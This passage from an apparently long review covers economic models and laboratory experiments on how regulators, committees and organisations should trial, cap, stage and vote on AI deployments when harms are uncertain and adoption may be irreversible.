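The last term is the expected second-year loss from adoption that the body regrets and cannot reverse. It grows with the square of x because a larger share makes the body both more likely to discover harm and more exposed to it. The best share is (1 − 1.3q)/(5.4q), capped at full adoption, which is best when the chance of harm, q, is below about 15 percent. Above that, the best share falls steadily to about 41 percent when the chance of harm is 29 percent, where the plan is worth nothing. If the chance of harm is any higher, the body should not start.

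These cutoffs come from working through the set-up of Gans's model. The formulas printed in his January 2024 draft give a reversible cutoff of 61 percent and an upper irreversible cutoff of 33 percent, apparently because of algebra errors. For instance, at a 50 percent chance of harm, which is below the printed reversible cutoff, full reversible adoption would lose 0.55 on average, so it cannot be the right choice.

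Gans compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning, which works as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how much AI the body should adopt in the first year under each assumption. The last column is for the case where a year of research would certainly reveal any harm.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from research, irreversible |
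|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | Wait |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | Wait |
| 35% | None | All | None | Wait |
| 45% | None | None | None | Wait |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use leads an optimistic oversight body to adopt less at first and a mildly pessimistic one to adopt more. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the body holds back almost a third of its adoption until it knows more. At 27 percent, it adopts a technology it would otherwise have refused. In either case, the body should adopt nothing in the first year if research can show whether the technology is harmful.

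Research is most valuable in the rows for a 35 and 45 percent chance of harm. There, a body that can learn only from irreversible use refuses AI and never finds out whether it was right, while one that can rely on research waits a year and then adopts AI if it proves harmless. At a 35 percent chance of harm, waiting for research has an expected value of 0.585. Gans therefore suggests making lab learning more precise, since it may be the cheapest way to learn.

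Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Gans expects laboratory evidence to carry over where the process stays the same outside the laboratory, as with drugs, medical treatments and building materials, but to carry over poorly where people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI might demoralise students by making assessment harder, for example, or help them over the longer term through personal tuition, and a short test would not show which effect was stronger. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first but have broad effects on behaviour once millions of people used it. An oversight body could easily face both kinds of harm in one product. With a tutoring system, a laboratory can count factual errors but cannot measure the effect on students' motivation.

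### How much a small trial reveals

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans recommends small experiments that could identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. His formal model gives only limited support for this. With the numbers above, an irreversible trial is never worth running at less than about 41 percent of full scale, because a trial a tenth of the size has only a tenth of the chance of revealing harm.

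*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes instead that the first users provide the most information and later users add progressively less. This assumption greatly affects which choice is best. If using AI at 5 percent of full scale were certain to reveal any harm, a permanent trial of that size would be the best choice in Gans's example for any chance of harm between about 15 and 77 percent. Whether a small trial would reveal this much depends on how common the harm is and who the first users are.

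In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. A tax on expected harm fails because the regulator doesn't know how large the tax must be to change a developer's decision. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow full release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to permit wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product. It can make both decisions without knowing what the developer believes.

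The model allows short-run and long-run harms to differ, so some uncertainty remains after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues say that a trial is valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. Their second step, the order to withdraw, also relies on reversibility.

### A cap on the rate of expansion

An oversight body will learn about most AI systems both from their use and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* models both. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. More information arrives as use grows and as time passes, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so a trial would have to be both large and long to reveal it.

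Koh and Sanguanmoo again assume, as in their earlier model of a fee and a hard limit, that the firm is more eager to expand than the regulator and may know more. They now propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of use in each period and charges the firm nothing below the cap. The regulator sets each new cap using what it has learned by then.

The regulator finds the right cap by working out how far it would expand if it ran the deployment itself with only its own information. In Gans's irreversible example, with a 20 percent chance of harm, the cap in the first year is 69 percent of full adoption. If no harm appears that year, the regulator raises the cap to 100 percent. If harm does appear, the cap stays at 69 percent because nobody can reduce what is already in use.

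Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other system of charges and limits gives society a better guaranteed result. The guarantee holds for every way the firm might privately learn and every degree of eagerness the model allows. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator cannot do better than the path it would choose for itself. The harder part of the proof is showing that private knowledge never makes the result worse than that. A firm under the cap might deploy more slowly than the cap allows, either because it has learned something discouraging or because it expects to learn more soon. Since the firm is more eager than society to deploy, any delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society.

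The second theorem concerns whether a regulator would want to keep the rule it announces. A firm that expects the regulator to give way later may behave differently from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. Other rules can match its guarantee at the outset, such as one that reduces the firm's charges as it approaches the cap. But once deployment was under way, the regulator would do better to remove that reduction, because the firm would then sometimes stop earlier, to society's benefit.

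The speed limit avoids this problem because each cap is what the regulator would choose at that moment anyway, so the regulator doesn't need to bind itself or convince the firm that it will keep its word. This is an advantage for a regulator whose leadership changes with elections. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator's aims stay the same. A new government that cared less about harm would want a different cap and could choose one; the theorem doesn't rule that out.

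The worst-case guarantee protects society against the least favourable combination of what the firm knows and what it wants, but it doesn't assume that the technology is as harmful as it could be. The regulator still needs a belief about how likely harm is and an estimate of how bad it would be, and if those are wrong, the cap will be wrong too. The model also assumes that the firm and the regulator begin with the same belief, that the firm is never more cautious than society, and that the regulator can measure the level of use and enforce the cap.

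Like the earlier hard limit, a speed limit will hold back some firms that know their product is safe. Restraint can also come too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This judgement relies on hindsight, so it doesn't establish whether a pause was reasonable given what people knew in 2023.

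### Expand, continue the trial or stop

An oversight body running a single trial needs to know when to end it, and research on business investment offers a rule. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) studies a firm that runs a pilot and can, at any moment, expand it permanently, abandon it or carry on. Its example is the American steelmaker Nucor, which built a pilot plant for an unproven casting method in 1989 and began adding more plants in 1992, after the pilot succeeded. The equipment was useless for anything else, so Nucor could not have recovered its money if the method had failed at scale.

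The pilot either makes or loses money on average, but its results vary randomly, so the firm never knows for certain which. It updates its belief continuously as results come in. Kwon and Lippman show that the best policy has two thresholds. The firm should expand when its confidence in the project reaches the upper threshold, abandon the project when its confidence falls to the lower one, and continue the pilot in between. The single-decision-maker models with one cutoff belief have no such middle region, because the decision-maker chooses only whether to keep using the system.

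Suppose a pilot gains 1 unit a year if the system is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Expanding doubles those figures and removes the option to stop. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a standard deviation of about 1 in yearly results, Kwon and Lippman's equations imply expanding when the probability that the system is good rises to about 97 percent and halting when it falls to about 3 percent. Starting from an even chance, the pilot lasts 1.7 years on average. A body that considered only expected gains would expand at any probability above 50 percent.

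If results vary by 3 a year instead, the thresholds move to about 84 and 16 percent, and the pilot lasts about 5 years on average. When evidence is noisier, the body should settle for less certainty because more would take too long to reach, but it still has to wait longer for a decision. Kwon and Lippman found, however, that once results are already very noisy, more noise can either lengthen or shorten the pilot, depending on the other numbers in the model. In some cases the evidence arrives so slowly that the firm does best to decide almost immediately.

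They also considered a firm that can still abandon the project after expanding. Such a firm should be more patient with a disappointing pilot, because the option to abandon the project later makes expansion more attractive. When results are nearly free of noise, it should also expand at a lower level of confidence than a firm without that option.

Kwon and Lippman's rule could help an oversight body because it treats continuing a trial as an option alongside expanding and stopping. The body could state in advance how confident it would need to be to expand and how doubtful to stop. However, the rule assumes that a project that is good in the pilot stays good at scale. Wider deployment of an AI system may bring different users and new kinds of misuse, and the body would then be relying on evidence about a somewhat different system.

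### Degrees of irreversibility in AI

Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible, while Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector some probability of being unable to reverse it. Real AI deployments vary widely in how reversible they are, depending mainly on who holds the system and how much others have come to depend on it.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can withdraw it within hours, either from everyone or from one group of customers. Software the model wrote stays in use after withdrawal, and criminals keep any knowledge they gained from it. But withdrawal ends further use of the model, so the versions of this section's models in which deployment can be undone are a reasonable first approximation.

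Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is nearly irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. This is the difficulty behind the US government's decision on open weights. Publishing weights also rules out partial release, the middle option in Gans's model, because a developer cannot publish them to only 69 percent of the public. If the body must choose between full release and none, and only public release can reveal harm, the cutoff in Gans's example goes back to a 25 percent chance of harm, the same as if the body could learn nothing, because the evidence arrives too late to act on.

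Developers can improve on this by hosting a model before publishing its weights. The hosted period serves as Kwon and Lippman's pilot, and publication is the permanent expansion. A developer or regulator could require much more confidence for publication than for hosting. Hosting would not reveal everything, since people who have the weights can remove safeguards that a host would keep.

Reliance falls between these extremes, and it builds up gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are in use in secondary schools, it may be impossible to remove them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The supplier could switch off the service in an afternoon, but by then the school might have rewritten its courses around the system, let experienced staff go and taken in pupils who had never worked without it. A trial that the school could have ended easily in its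 first term may be very hard to end in its fifth year, even though no decision along the way looked permanent.

Whole industries can become dependent in a similar way. Gans warns that by the time the harms of one approach to AI become clear, developers may have developed it so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He compares this with nuclear power, where military priorities shaped early technology choices that later proved hard to change. He recommends public funding for alternatives while one approach dominates the market, so that an alternative is available if a regulator discovers a harm.

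An oversight body can therefore influence how reversible a deployment is. It can require a hospital to keep staff who are able to work without the system, make a supplier return records in a usable form, or end contracts before users depend too heavily on the system. These measures cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, but they allow deployment to start safely sooner. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, cutting the share of trapped sectors from one in two to one in ten brought full adoption forward by about 20 years.

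## Models of committees and electorates

The models so far treat an oversight body as a single person. Real bodies vote, and their members may gain or lose differently from the same AI system or disagree about how good it is. Voting can lead a body to refuse a trial that would benefit most of its members, or to continue a failing trial long after most of the people who started it have come to doubt it.

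### When nobody knows who will gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority. The paper is about trade policy, but its numbers also fit a decision about AI.

Suppose a district of 100 schools votes on replacing its tutoring programme with an AI system. Forty schools already have suitable equipment and know that they would gain 0.2 each. The other 60 know that 20 of them would gain 0.2 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each, but nobody can tell which. Each of these 60 schools expects to lose about 0.067, so the proposal fails 60 to 40. If every school had known its own result in advance, the proposal would have passed 60 to 40, and the district would have had a net gain of 4.

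The schools in this example know the odds and don't mind taking risks. The proposal fails because the 20 schools that would also have gained from it can't tell in advance that they would.

Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Suppose only 10 schools are sure to gain, by 0.3 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none knows in advance which group it is in. Each of the 90 therefore expects a small gain of 0.015, so every school votes yes. Afterwards, 70 schools know they have lost and can vote to repeal the change.

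Fernandez and Rodrik argue that these two errors differ in how long they last. A district that adopts the system learns who gained and can vote again, while one that refuses it learns nothing and has no reason to change its vote. Over time, this favours the existing arrangement. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business owners, who later became the policy's strongest defenders.

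Repeal can also be a mistake if everyone's gains and losses count. In the second example, the 30 winners gain 9 in total and the 70 losers lose about 4.7, so repealing the system makes the district worse off overall, even though most schools are better off without it.

Voters can also reject a reform because they expect it to be repealed. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people must pay to retrain before they find out whether they can benefit from the reform. If they expect a later vote to reverse it, retraining may not be worthwhile, and they may vote against a temporary reform that they would have accepted as a permanent one. A short trial of an AI system could lose votes for the same reason, although a single decision-maker would find a reversible trial more attractive.

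A later comment with the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that repeal may be less likely than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. Reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards, and they then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. This makes good reforms more durable, but it would also make a bad AI system harder to remove once enough schools had reorganised around it.

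### Why a committee gives up early

Members often find out at different times whether a system suits them, and each discovery affects how the others vote. Strulovici models this by extending a single decision-maker's choice between a safe and an uncertain option to a group in which the uncertain option suits only some members.

Suppose the departments of a hospital must share one AI diagnostic system. They can vote at any time, by simple majority, to return to their old methods. Each department has the same payoffs as the hospital in the earlier example. The old methods yield 1 a year (s), a system that suits the department yields 3 (g), and an unsuitable system yields nothing. The departments' results are independent, and each department votes in its own interest.

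A department's first catch proves that the system suits it, and from then on it always votes to keep the system. The other departments remain unsure. They share an estimate p of the chance that the system suits any one of them, and p falls over time.

An unsure department faces two dangers. Once the known winners have a majority, they will keep the system permanently, even for departments it doesn't suit, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Before then, the unsure departments can end the trial, so a department may lose a system that works for it, which he calls winner frustration. Someone deciding alone faces neither danger, because they can keep the system if it works and drop it if it doesn't.

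The loser trap is easiest to see when the winners are one short of a majority. The pivotal voter, whose vote decides the outcome, is then an unsure department. It is indifferent between continuing for a moment and stopping when

pg + λp(g − s)/r + λpm(pg − s)/r = s.

As before, λ is the rate of catches and r is the discount rate. The number of other unsure departments, m, is (N − 1)/2 in a group of N departments.

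The first two terms are the same as for a single decision-maker. The third term covers the chance that another department makthe next catch and gives the winners their majority. The system then stays permanently, and the unsure department gets pg a year on average instead of s. When pg is less than s, this term is negative, and its magnitude grows with the number of other departments that could complete the majority.

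With r/λ = 0.2 as before, the condition becomes 15mp² + (13 − 5m)p = 1. The table gives the solutions, and its last column shows how long the trial lasts if p starts at 0.5 and the winners remain one short of a majority.

| Departments | Known winners | Cutoff belief | Years before the trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.077 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.105 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.200 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.271 | 2.0 |
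| 101 | 50 | 0.320 | 1.5 |

As the group grows, the cutoff approaches 0.333, where a short-sighted decision-maker would stop. A member of a very large group has almost no influence over what happens after the trial and so has almost no use for its results.

These early endings reduce the departments' total gains. In the group of nine, the four known winners together gain 12 a year, while the old methods would yield only 9 for all nine departments. Counting everyone, the hospital should therefore keep the system for good, even if it suits none of the other five. The unsure departments vote to stop after 2.8 years because they ignore what the winners would lose.

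Winner frustration matters more early on. In a group of three with no catches yet, Strulovici's equations give a cutoff of about 0.173, so the trial ends after 3.1 years. If one department makes a catch before then, the other two continue for up to 4.3 years. They have more reason to continue because, if either of them makes a catch, the first winner will help that department keep the system. A planner who counted all three departments equally would wait 3.6 years for a first catch and, after seeing one, would never stop.

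Faster learning doesn't remove the problem. In a group of 21 with ten known winners, the unsure departments would stop the trial if they put their own chance of being winners below 0.267, however quickly further use would show whether each of them wins or loses. Someone deciding alone would always continue the trial in that case, because they would find out quickly and lose little in the meantime.

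Strulovici's result depends on members having separate stakes. If a system is good or bad for everyone alike, the loser trap disappears and a committee can run the trial for as long as a single decision-maker with good judgment would. His model is therefore more relevant to a school or labour-market system that helps some people and hurts others than to an AI model that might cause a disaster for everyone. Concentrated power also reduces the bias. If four of nine members are certain to gain and four are certain to lose, the ninth will have the deciding vote both now and later, and can act almost as if alone.

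### Changing the number of votes required

Requiring unanimity to continue removes the loser trap, because no department can be forced to keep the system. But it also lets any department end the trial for everyone, which makes being a winner less valuable. In the group of three with one known winner, this rule raises the cutoff from 0.105 to about 0.169, and the trial ends about a year earlier. Requiring unanimity to stop protects winners but may trap losers for good. Strulovici proves that for any two fixed vote requirements, each is better than the other in some circumstances.

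A voting requirement that changes over time can do better than a fixed one. If a good system produces successes, the number of known winners should grow during the trial, so the number of votes needed to continue should grow too. In the group of three, the trial should run for 3.6 years regardless of how the departments vote. After that, it should continue as long as at least one department supports it, since one winner gains as much as all three departments would get from the old methods. In a group of nine, the requirement should eventually reach three votes. With the right schedule, the group makes the same decisions as a planner who took everyone's gains and losses into account.

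Members would agree to this schedule at the start, when they all have the same prospects, but keeping to it is difficult. Strulovici shows that the result fails if members can choose a new requirement at each vote, because when unsure members have control, they will choose one that serves only themselves. Committing to the system for a fixed term is usually a poor substitute, since the group cannot respond to what it learns during the term.

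Software can enforce a changing vote requirement. Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to run it, already varies its requirements during each vote and carries out the results automatically. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, tested a different schedule on Polkadot's past votes. It would have settled the median vote on day 11 of 28 and changed fewer than 2 percent of outcomes. Unlike Strulovici's, their schedule relaxes as the deadline approaches, because they want to know how soon early votes reveal what a majority already prefers. The paper shows that a changing requirement is practical but offers no evidence on how long a trial should last.

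Strulovici's rising schedule is also designed for good-news learning. When accidents are the informative events, a committee may wrongly refuse to start a trial because each member fears having an accident and then being outvoted by those who haven't had one. It may also continue a trial too long once it has started.

Suppose a department gains 1 a year from an AI system if the system suits it and loses 2 a year if it doesn't. After accidents in four of nine departments, the other five are still a majority, and each month without an accident makes them more confident that the system suits them. They can vote to continue, although even if they are right, they gain a total of 5 a year while the other four lose 8.

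When both successes and accidents are informative, a committee may reject a system with a higher expected yield than the safe option. Suppose three members vote by simple majority. If one member suffers an accident, the other two become bolder, because that member will vote against the system and neither of them can be forced to keep it. If one member has a success, the other two become more cautious, because a second success would create a majority that could force the third member to keep the system. The group therefore tends to continue after an accident and stop after a success. If the potential losses are large and learning is slow, all three may prefer not to start.

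### Compensating the losers

In the first example of the 100 schools, the 40 schools that are sure to gain could pay the other 60 for their support. If each of the 40 paid 0.11, each of the 60 would receive about 0.073, more than the 0.067 they expect to lose. The proposal would pass, and each of the 40 would still gain 0.09.

The district could instead promise to compensate the losers once it knew who they were. But by then the 60 winners would be a majority and could vote to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that, for this reason, voters may not believe such promises. Paying in advance avoids the problem, although some of the money goes to schools that turn out not to need it.

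*Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, by Anesi and Bowen, models a committee that chooses in each period between a risky reform and a policy with known returns. Without redistribution, the committee almost always experiments too much or too little. If members can redistribute even a tiny amount and none has a veto, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no member gains by departing) in which the committee experiments optimally. If any member has a veto, such an equilibrium exists only when members can redistribute enough.

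Anesi and Bowen conclude that vetoes obstruct good experimentation more than limits on compensation do, which is a reason not to let every affected group block an AI trial. However, they show only that a good equilibrium exists. The same committee might settle into a worse one, and members may not trust each other to keep paying compensation.

### When the doubters leave

*Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) studies organisations whose members can leave, unlike those in Strulovici's model, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. An organisation can continue a failing trial forever, even though its members learn correctly from every year of failure.

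In their main model, a risky policy is equally good or bad for everyone, but members begin with different beliefs about which it is. The member with the median belief decides whether the organisation keeps trying the policy. Members can leave at any time for an alternative that is worth less to them than the organisation's safe policy. As failures accumulate, everyone becomes more pessimistic, and the most pessimistic members leave and lose their votes. The decision therefore passes to members who began more optimistic.

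Suppose an organisation is trying to build an AI product, with the same yields and rate of successes as in the hospital example. Members can get 0.8 a year elsewhere, and initial beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens if the project never succeeds. Its last column follows whoever was the median member at the start, whether or not they stay.

| Years without a success | Share of the population still in the organisation | Median member's belief | Original median member's belief |
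|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.42 | 0.01 |

If the original median member had kept control, the project would have ended after about six years. Instead, the current median member's belief never falls below 0.42. That is above even the short-sighted cutoff of 0.333, so the median member always sees good reason to continue. The organisation shrinks towards nothing without changing course. If it had to close or change policy below some minimum size, the trial would end at that point.

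The result depends on how attractive it is to leave. If initial beliefs are spread evenly, the trial never ends when the alternative is worth more than about 0.44. Above about 0.643, it never ends however beliefs are distributed, provided that some people start out close to certain. When the alternative is attractive enough, the safe policy's supporters leave before they can form a majority.

Gieczewski and Kosterina also allow the policy to benefit some members and not others, as in Strulovici's model. This makes endless trials more likely, because optimists can ally with members who have already benefited. Strulovici's early stopping therefore depends partly on doubters remaining in the group.

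Fear of a takeover by optimists can have the opposite effect. A median member who expects their successors to continue the trial for much too long may stop it early, while that is still possible. The same organisation could therefore stop too early or too late, depending on what its members expect of their successors.

Gieczewski and Kosterina's main business example is Theranos, which spent ten years and more than $100 million trying to run hundreds of medical tests on a single drop of blood. Its board nearly removed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, early on. She kept control for many more years because too many people who had lost faith in her quit before they could form a majority. The company eventually launched inaccurate and fraudulent tests.

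They describe the biotechnology company Moderna in similar terms. By 2016 it had run into technical obstacles and lost senior staff, and those who remained were devoted to its mission. It later developed one of the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. Devoted staff and repeated disappointments therefore do not prove that a company should have stopped. A few chosen cases also cannot show how often the mechanism leads to a mistake.

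The model fits an AI company best if its staff or directors influence major decisions and can easily find other work. If the people most worried about a system resign, those who remain may sincerely believe that the evidence supports continuing. The model fits a regulator or a national electorate less well, because few people emigrate over one AI policy. It also assumes that people who leave escape the consequences. If an AI system harms outsiders, critics who resign lose their say in the decision without protecting anyone from the system.

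Some forms of ownership can prevent endless trials. When risk-averse investors own a company's present and future profits and can trade its shares freely, a shrinking group of optimists eventually cannot afford to hold all of its volatile stock. The share price falls, and more pessimistic investors buy control and end the trial. This corrects errors that reduce profits, but it would not stop a product that made money for shareholders while harming others.

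### Should irreversible steps need a supermajority?

A common suggestion is to require more votes for irreversible decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this idea to a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A board of technical experts would decide reversible matters, such as changes to reporting requirements, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority for more consequential and potentially irreversible steps, such as using a newly trained model inside the project or resuming training after a pause.

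*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can approve an irreversible project now or wait a period while members learn more about how it would affect them. The best rule in the model is a supermajority, but the group may approve a project immediately under a supermajority rule when it would have waited under a simple majority.

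A variation on the housing advice example shows how this can happen. Suppose the council has five members, each representing one district. Closing the advice office is permanent. Each district independently has a 55 percent chance of gaining 1 a year from the AI system and a 45 percent chance of losing 1. Next year, each member will learn from a study whether their district would gain or lose. The council again looks two years ahead.

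Switching now gives each district an expected gain of 0.2 over the two years. If the council waits and three votes are enough next year, the expected gain rises to about 0.24, so everyone prefers to wait. If four votes are needed next year, the expected gain from waiting falls to about 0.17, because two losing districts could block a system that helped the other three. All five members therefore vote to switch immediately, and the supermajority rule leads to the hasty, permanent decision it was meant to prevent. The council could avoid this by requiring four votes this year and three once the study is complete.

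The share of votes that should be required also depends on how much losers would lose compared with what winners would gain. Once members know how a permanent step will affect them, the step increases total welfare only if the share of winners exceeds b/(a + b), where a is each winner's gain and b is each loser's loss. If individual gains and losses are equal, a simple majority is the right requirement even though the step is permanent. If each loser loses three times as much as each winner gains, the share of winners must exceed 75 percent.

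A rule that requires every faction's consent can also block worthwhile projects once the factions learn who will benefit. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) considers two regions deciding whether to share the cost of a railway that will benefit only one of them. They can agree while neither knows which region will benefit. Once they find out, the region that won't benefit will block the railway permanently, even if its total benefit exceeds its cost. Ginzburg shows that the two sides never decide too early and sometimes wait too long, so a deadline often helps. More information could likewise make agreement harder for an AI system with uneven benefits, although this matters less when the main danger is a disaster that would harm both sides.

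Unlike these groups, the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would consist of experts judging a shared risk, who would disagree mainly about how likely a model is to be safe. If nine experts need six votes to proceed, the fourth most doubtful member has the deciding vote. This rule adds caution when opinions vary widely, but not when all nine members share the same mistaken confidence. In the earlier example of lasting harm, a step was justified only if the body was at least 81 percent sure that the system was good. If all nine members are 70 percent sure and each votes yes because that is better than even, the step still passes unanimously. The board therefore needs an explicit standard of confidence as well as a voting rule.

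Her rules for pausing training need a separate justification. She would require a supermajority to resume, because resuming could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Any member of the technical staff could order an initial halt, while longer halts would need more senior approval. Making it easy to stop and hard to restart is sensible when another step might be catastrophic. But if a deployment is reversible and only real use can test it, the same rules could make a mistaken halt permanent, because the last few members needed for a supermajority would see no new evidence.

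Simple majorities for reversible decisions, the other half of the proposal, do not guarantee good judgement either. In Strulovici's hospital, a simple majority ends the trial too soon even though departments can reverse the system at any time, while in Gieczewski and Kosterina's organisation a simple majority never ends the trial. Growing reliance can also make a reversible decision permanent, so a body should periodically review which voting rule applies.

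The table lists conditions that push an oversight body towards each mistake.

| What varies | Conditions favouring under-experimentation | Conditions favouring over-experimentation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Most members don't know how they would fare and expect a small loss on average | A majority expects to gain and can ignore a minority's larger losses |
| What the evidence looks like | Successes are informative, and silence discourages unsure members | Accidents are informative, and silence encourages members who haven't had one |
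| Size of the body | Many members with separate stakes, each with little control over later votes | A few members who benefit from a system whose harms fall on others |
| Membership | Members cannot leave, or the current majority fears a later takeover by optimists | Doubters can leave cheaply and lose their votes when they do |
| Votes needed to continue | Unanimity, or a veto for each affected group | A simple majority when each loser loses much more than each winner gains |
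| Permanent steps | Every faction must agree, and evidence will show which one loses | A high vote requirement stays in force after the evidence arrives, so members approve early |
| Compensation and adaptation | Losers don't trust promises of later payment | Members have reorganised around the system and vote to keep it |

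## Laboratory experiments on trial and error

Strulovici's model predicts that a committee will often abandon a worthwhile trial because its unsure members fear that others will later outvote them. Economists have tested this in laboratory games with paid players, where an experimenter can calculate exactly when a trial should end, which nobody can do for a real oversight body. Players usually give up on a trial too soon, even when they decide alone. They also sometimes adopt a risky project permanently on weak evidence, and in one experiment this error reversed the expected ranking of two voting rules.

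### Giving up alone

In *Exploration versus exploitation*, Hudja and Woods (2024) tested the single decision-maker's problem from Keller and colleagues' paper. Participants could switch between the safe option and the risky one at almost any moment, so Hudja and Woods could measure fairly precisely how long each person would wait for a first success.

Participants responded in the predicted direction when the experimenters changed the starting probability that the risky option was good, the safe payoff or the weight of the future. However, they responded too weakly to the first two and typically gave up earlier than the model predicts, as the short-sighted hospital board did. They weren't completely short-sighted, because the belief at which they stopped varied with the weight of the future. A person who ignored what a trial could teach would stop at the same belief however much the future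 mattered.

The cause is uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja suggested that dislike of risk contributed. The published paper concludes that it probably did not, and that the results are consistent with people holding incorrect beliefs about exploration. If incorrect beliefs are the cause, an oversight body might avoid some of the error by calculating in advance how long a good system could plausibly go without a success.

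Two earlier experiments are consistent with this. According to the review in *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), Meyer and Shi (1995) found a strong bias towards choices that looked best at the time. Anderson (2001, 2012) found that people experimented too little but would pay more for perfect information than theory predicts. An oversight body with the same preferences would fund a research programme more readily than a pilot, even when it would learn more from the pilot for the same money.

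People make the opposite error when they face several unknown options and no familiar one. Hudja and Woods (2024) report in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* that people then try inferior-looking options more often than they should. A council deciding whether to replace its own staff with an AI system might therefore stop too early, while a council choosing among five new AI suppliers might switch too often. But Cohen and Teodorescu (2021) argue in *On the Effect of Practice on Exploration and Exploitation of Options* that frequent switching can result from exploring too few strategies, as when someone keeps changing options and never tries staying with one.

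### Letting others go first

Hoelzemann and Klein placed people in groups of two or three who could see one another's choices and results. In some groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so players could learn from one another. In the rest, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so other players' results were no help.

Players experimented less when they could learn from others, especially at the beliefs where theory predicts that they will leave the experimenting to someone else, as each of the ten hospitals in the earlier example was tempted to do. They also earned more, because they used what the others discovered. In theory, the group could have earned even more if every player had kept experimenting until the point where a single decision-maker would stop. Instead, one player often experimented alone while the rest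 waited, and players switched back and forth between the two options. The effect was stronger in pairs than in groups of three.

### Groups that vote

Hudja's thesis also includes a direct test of Strulovici's model, in which groups of three decided by majority vote whether to continue. In cases where both groups and individuals should eventually have stopped, groups stopped sooner than people deciding alone, and sooner than was best for the group as a whole. They waited longer when more members had already learned that they would gain. These results support the model. However, both groups and individuals stopped earlier than it predicts, and additional treatments suggested that risk aversion and mistakes in updating beliefs were unlikely explanations. Voting therefore seems to add to people's existing tendency to stop early.

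Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, designed a shorter game to compare voting rules. Ninety-six undergraduates at George Mason University played it for 15 rounds in groups of three, with the groups reshuffled between rounds. A risky project would pay winners 500 tokens and losers 50, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Each player had an even chance of being a winner or a loser. A safe project would pay every player 350 tokens.

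The group first voted on whether to start a trial of the risky project. If the trial went ahead, each winner had a 50 percent chance of getting a public signal identifying them as a winner, and losers never got one. The group then voted on whether to continue. If the trial continued, each unidentified winner had another 50 percent chance of a signal, and a final vote decided which project to adopt. By then, a player without a signal had only a one-in-five chance of being a winner and could expect 140 tokens from the risky project, so they should have voted for the safe one.

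The best plan for the group is always to continue to the last vote and then adopt the risky project if at least two players have signals. Simple majority voting should make the group stop too early when exactly one player has a signal after the first stage. The game's payoffs imply that continuing would then gain that player about 46 tokens on average, while each of the other two would lose about 4 because one of them might get a signal and help impose the project on the other. Those two should therefore vote to stop, although the group would gain about 38 tokens in total by continuing.

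Half of the students voted by simple majority at all three stages. The others had no middle vote, so any trial they started ran to the end. In theory, this second rule is optimal. Given the payoffs, groups that played perfectly would earn about 47 tokens more than the safe project pays if they had no middle vote, and about 32 more if they voted at every stage.

Both did much worse than that, and the ranking reversed. After adjusting for differences in luck, Freer and colleagues estimated that groups under the supposedly optimal rule earned about 14 tokens less than the safe project would have paid, while groups that voted at every stage earned about 3 tokens less.

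### Why an extra vote helped

The table shows how often groups adopted the risky project. For groups with a middle vote, the figures include projects they stopped at that vote.

| Players with a signal by the end | Best decision for the group | Adopted, with a middle vote | Adopted, without a middle vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reject | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | Reject | 22% | 36% |
| 2 or 3 | Adopt | 75% | 94% |

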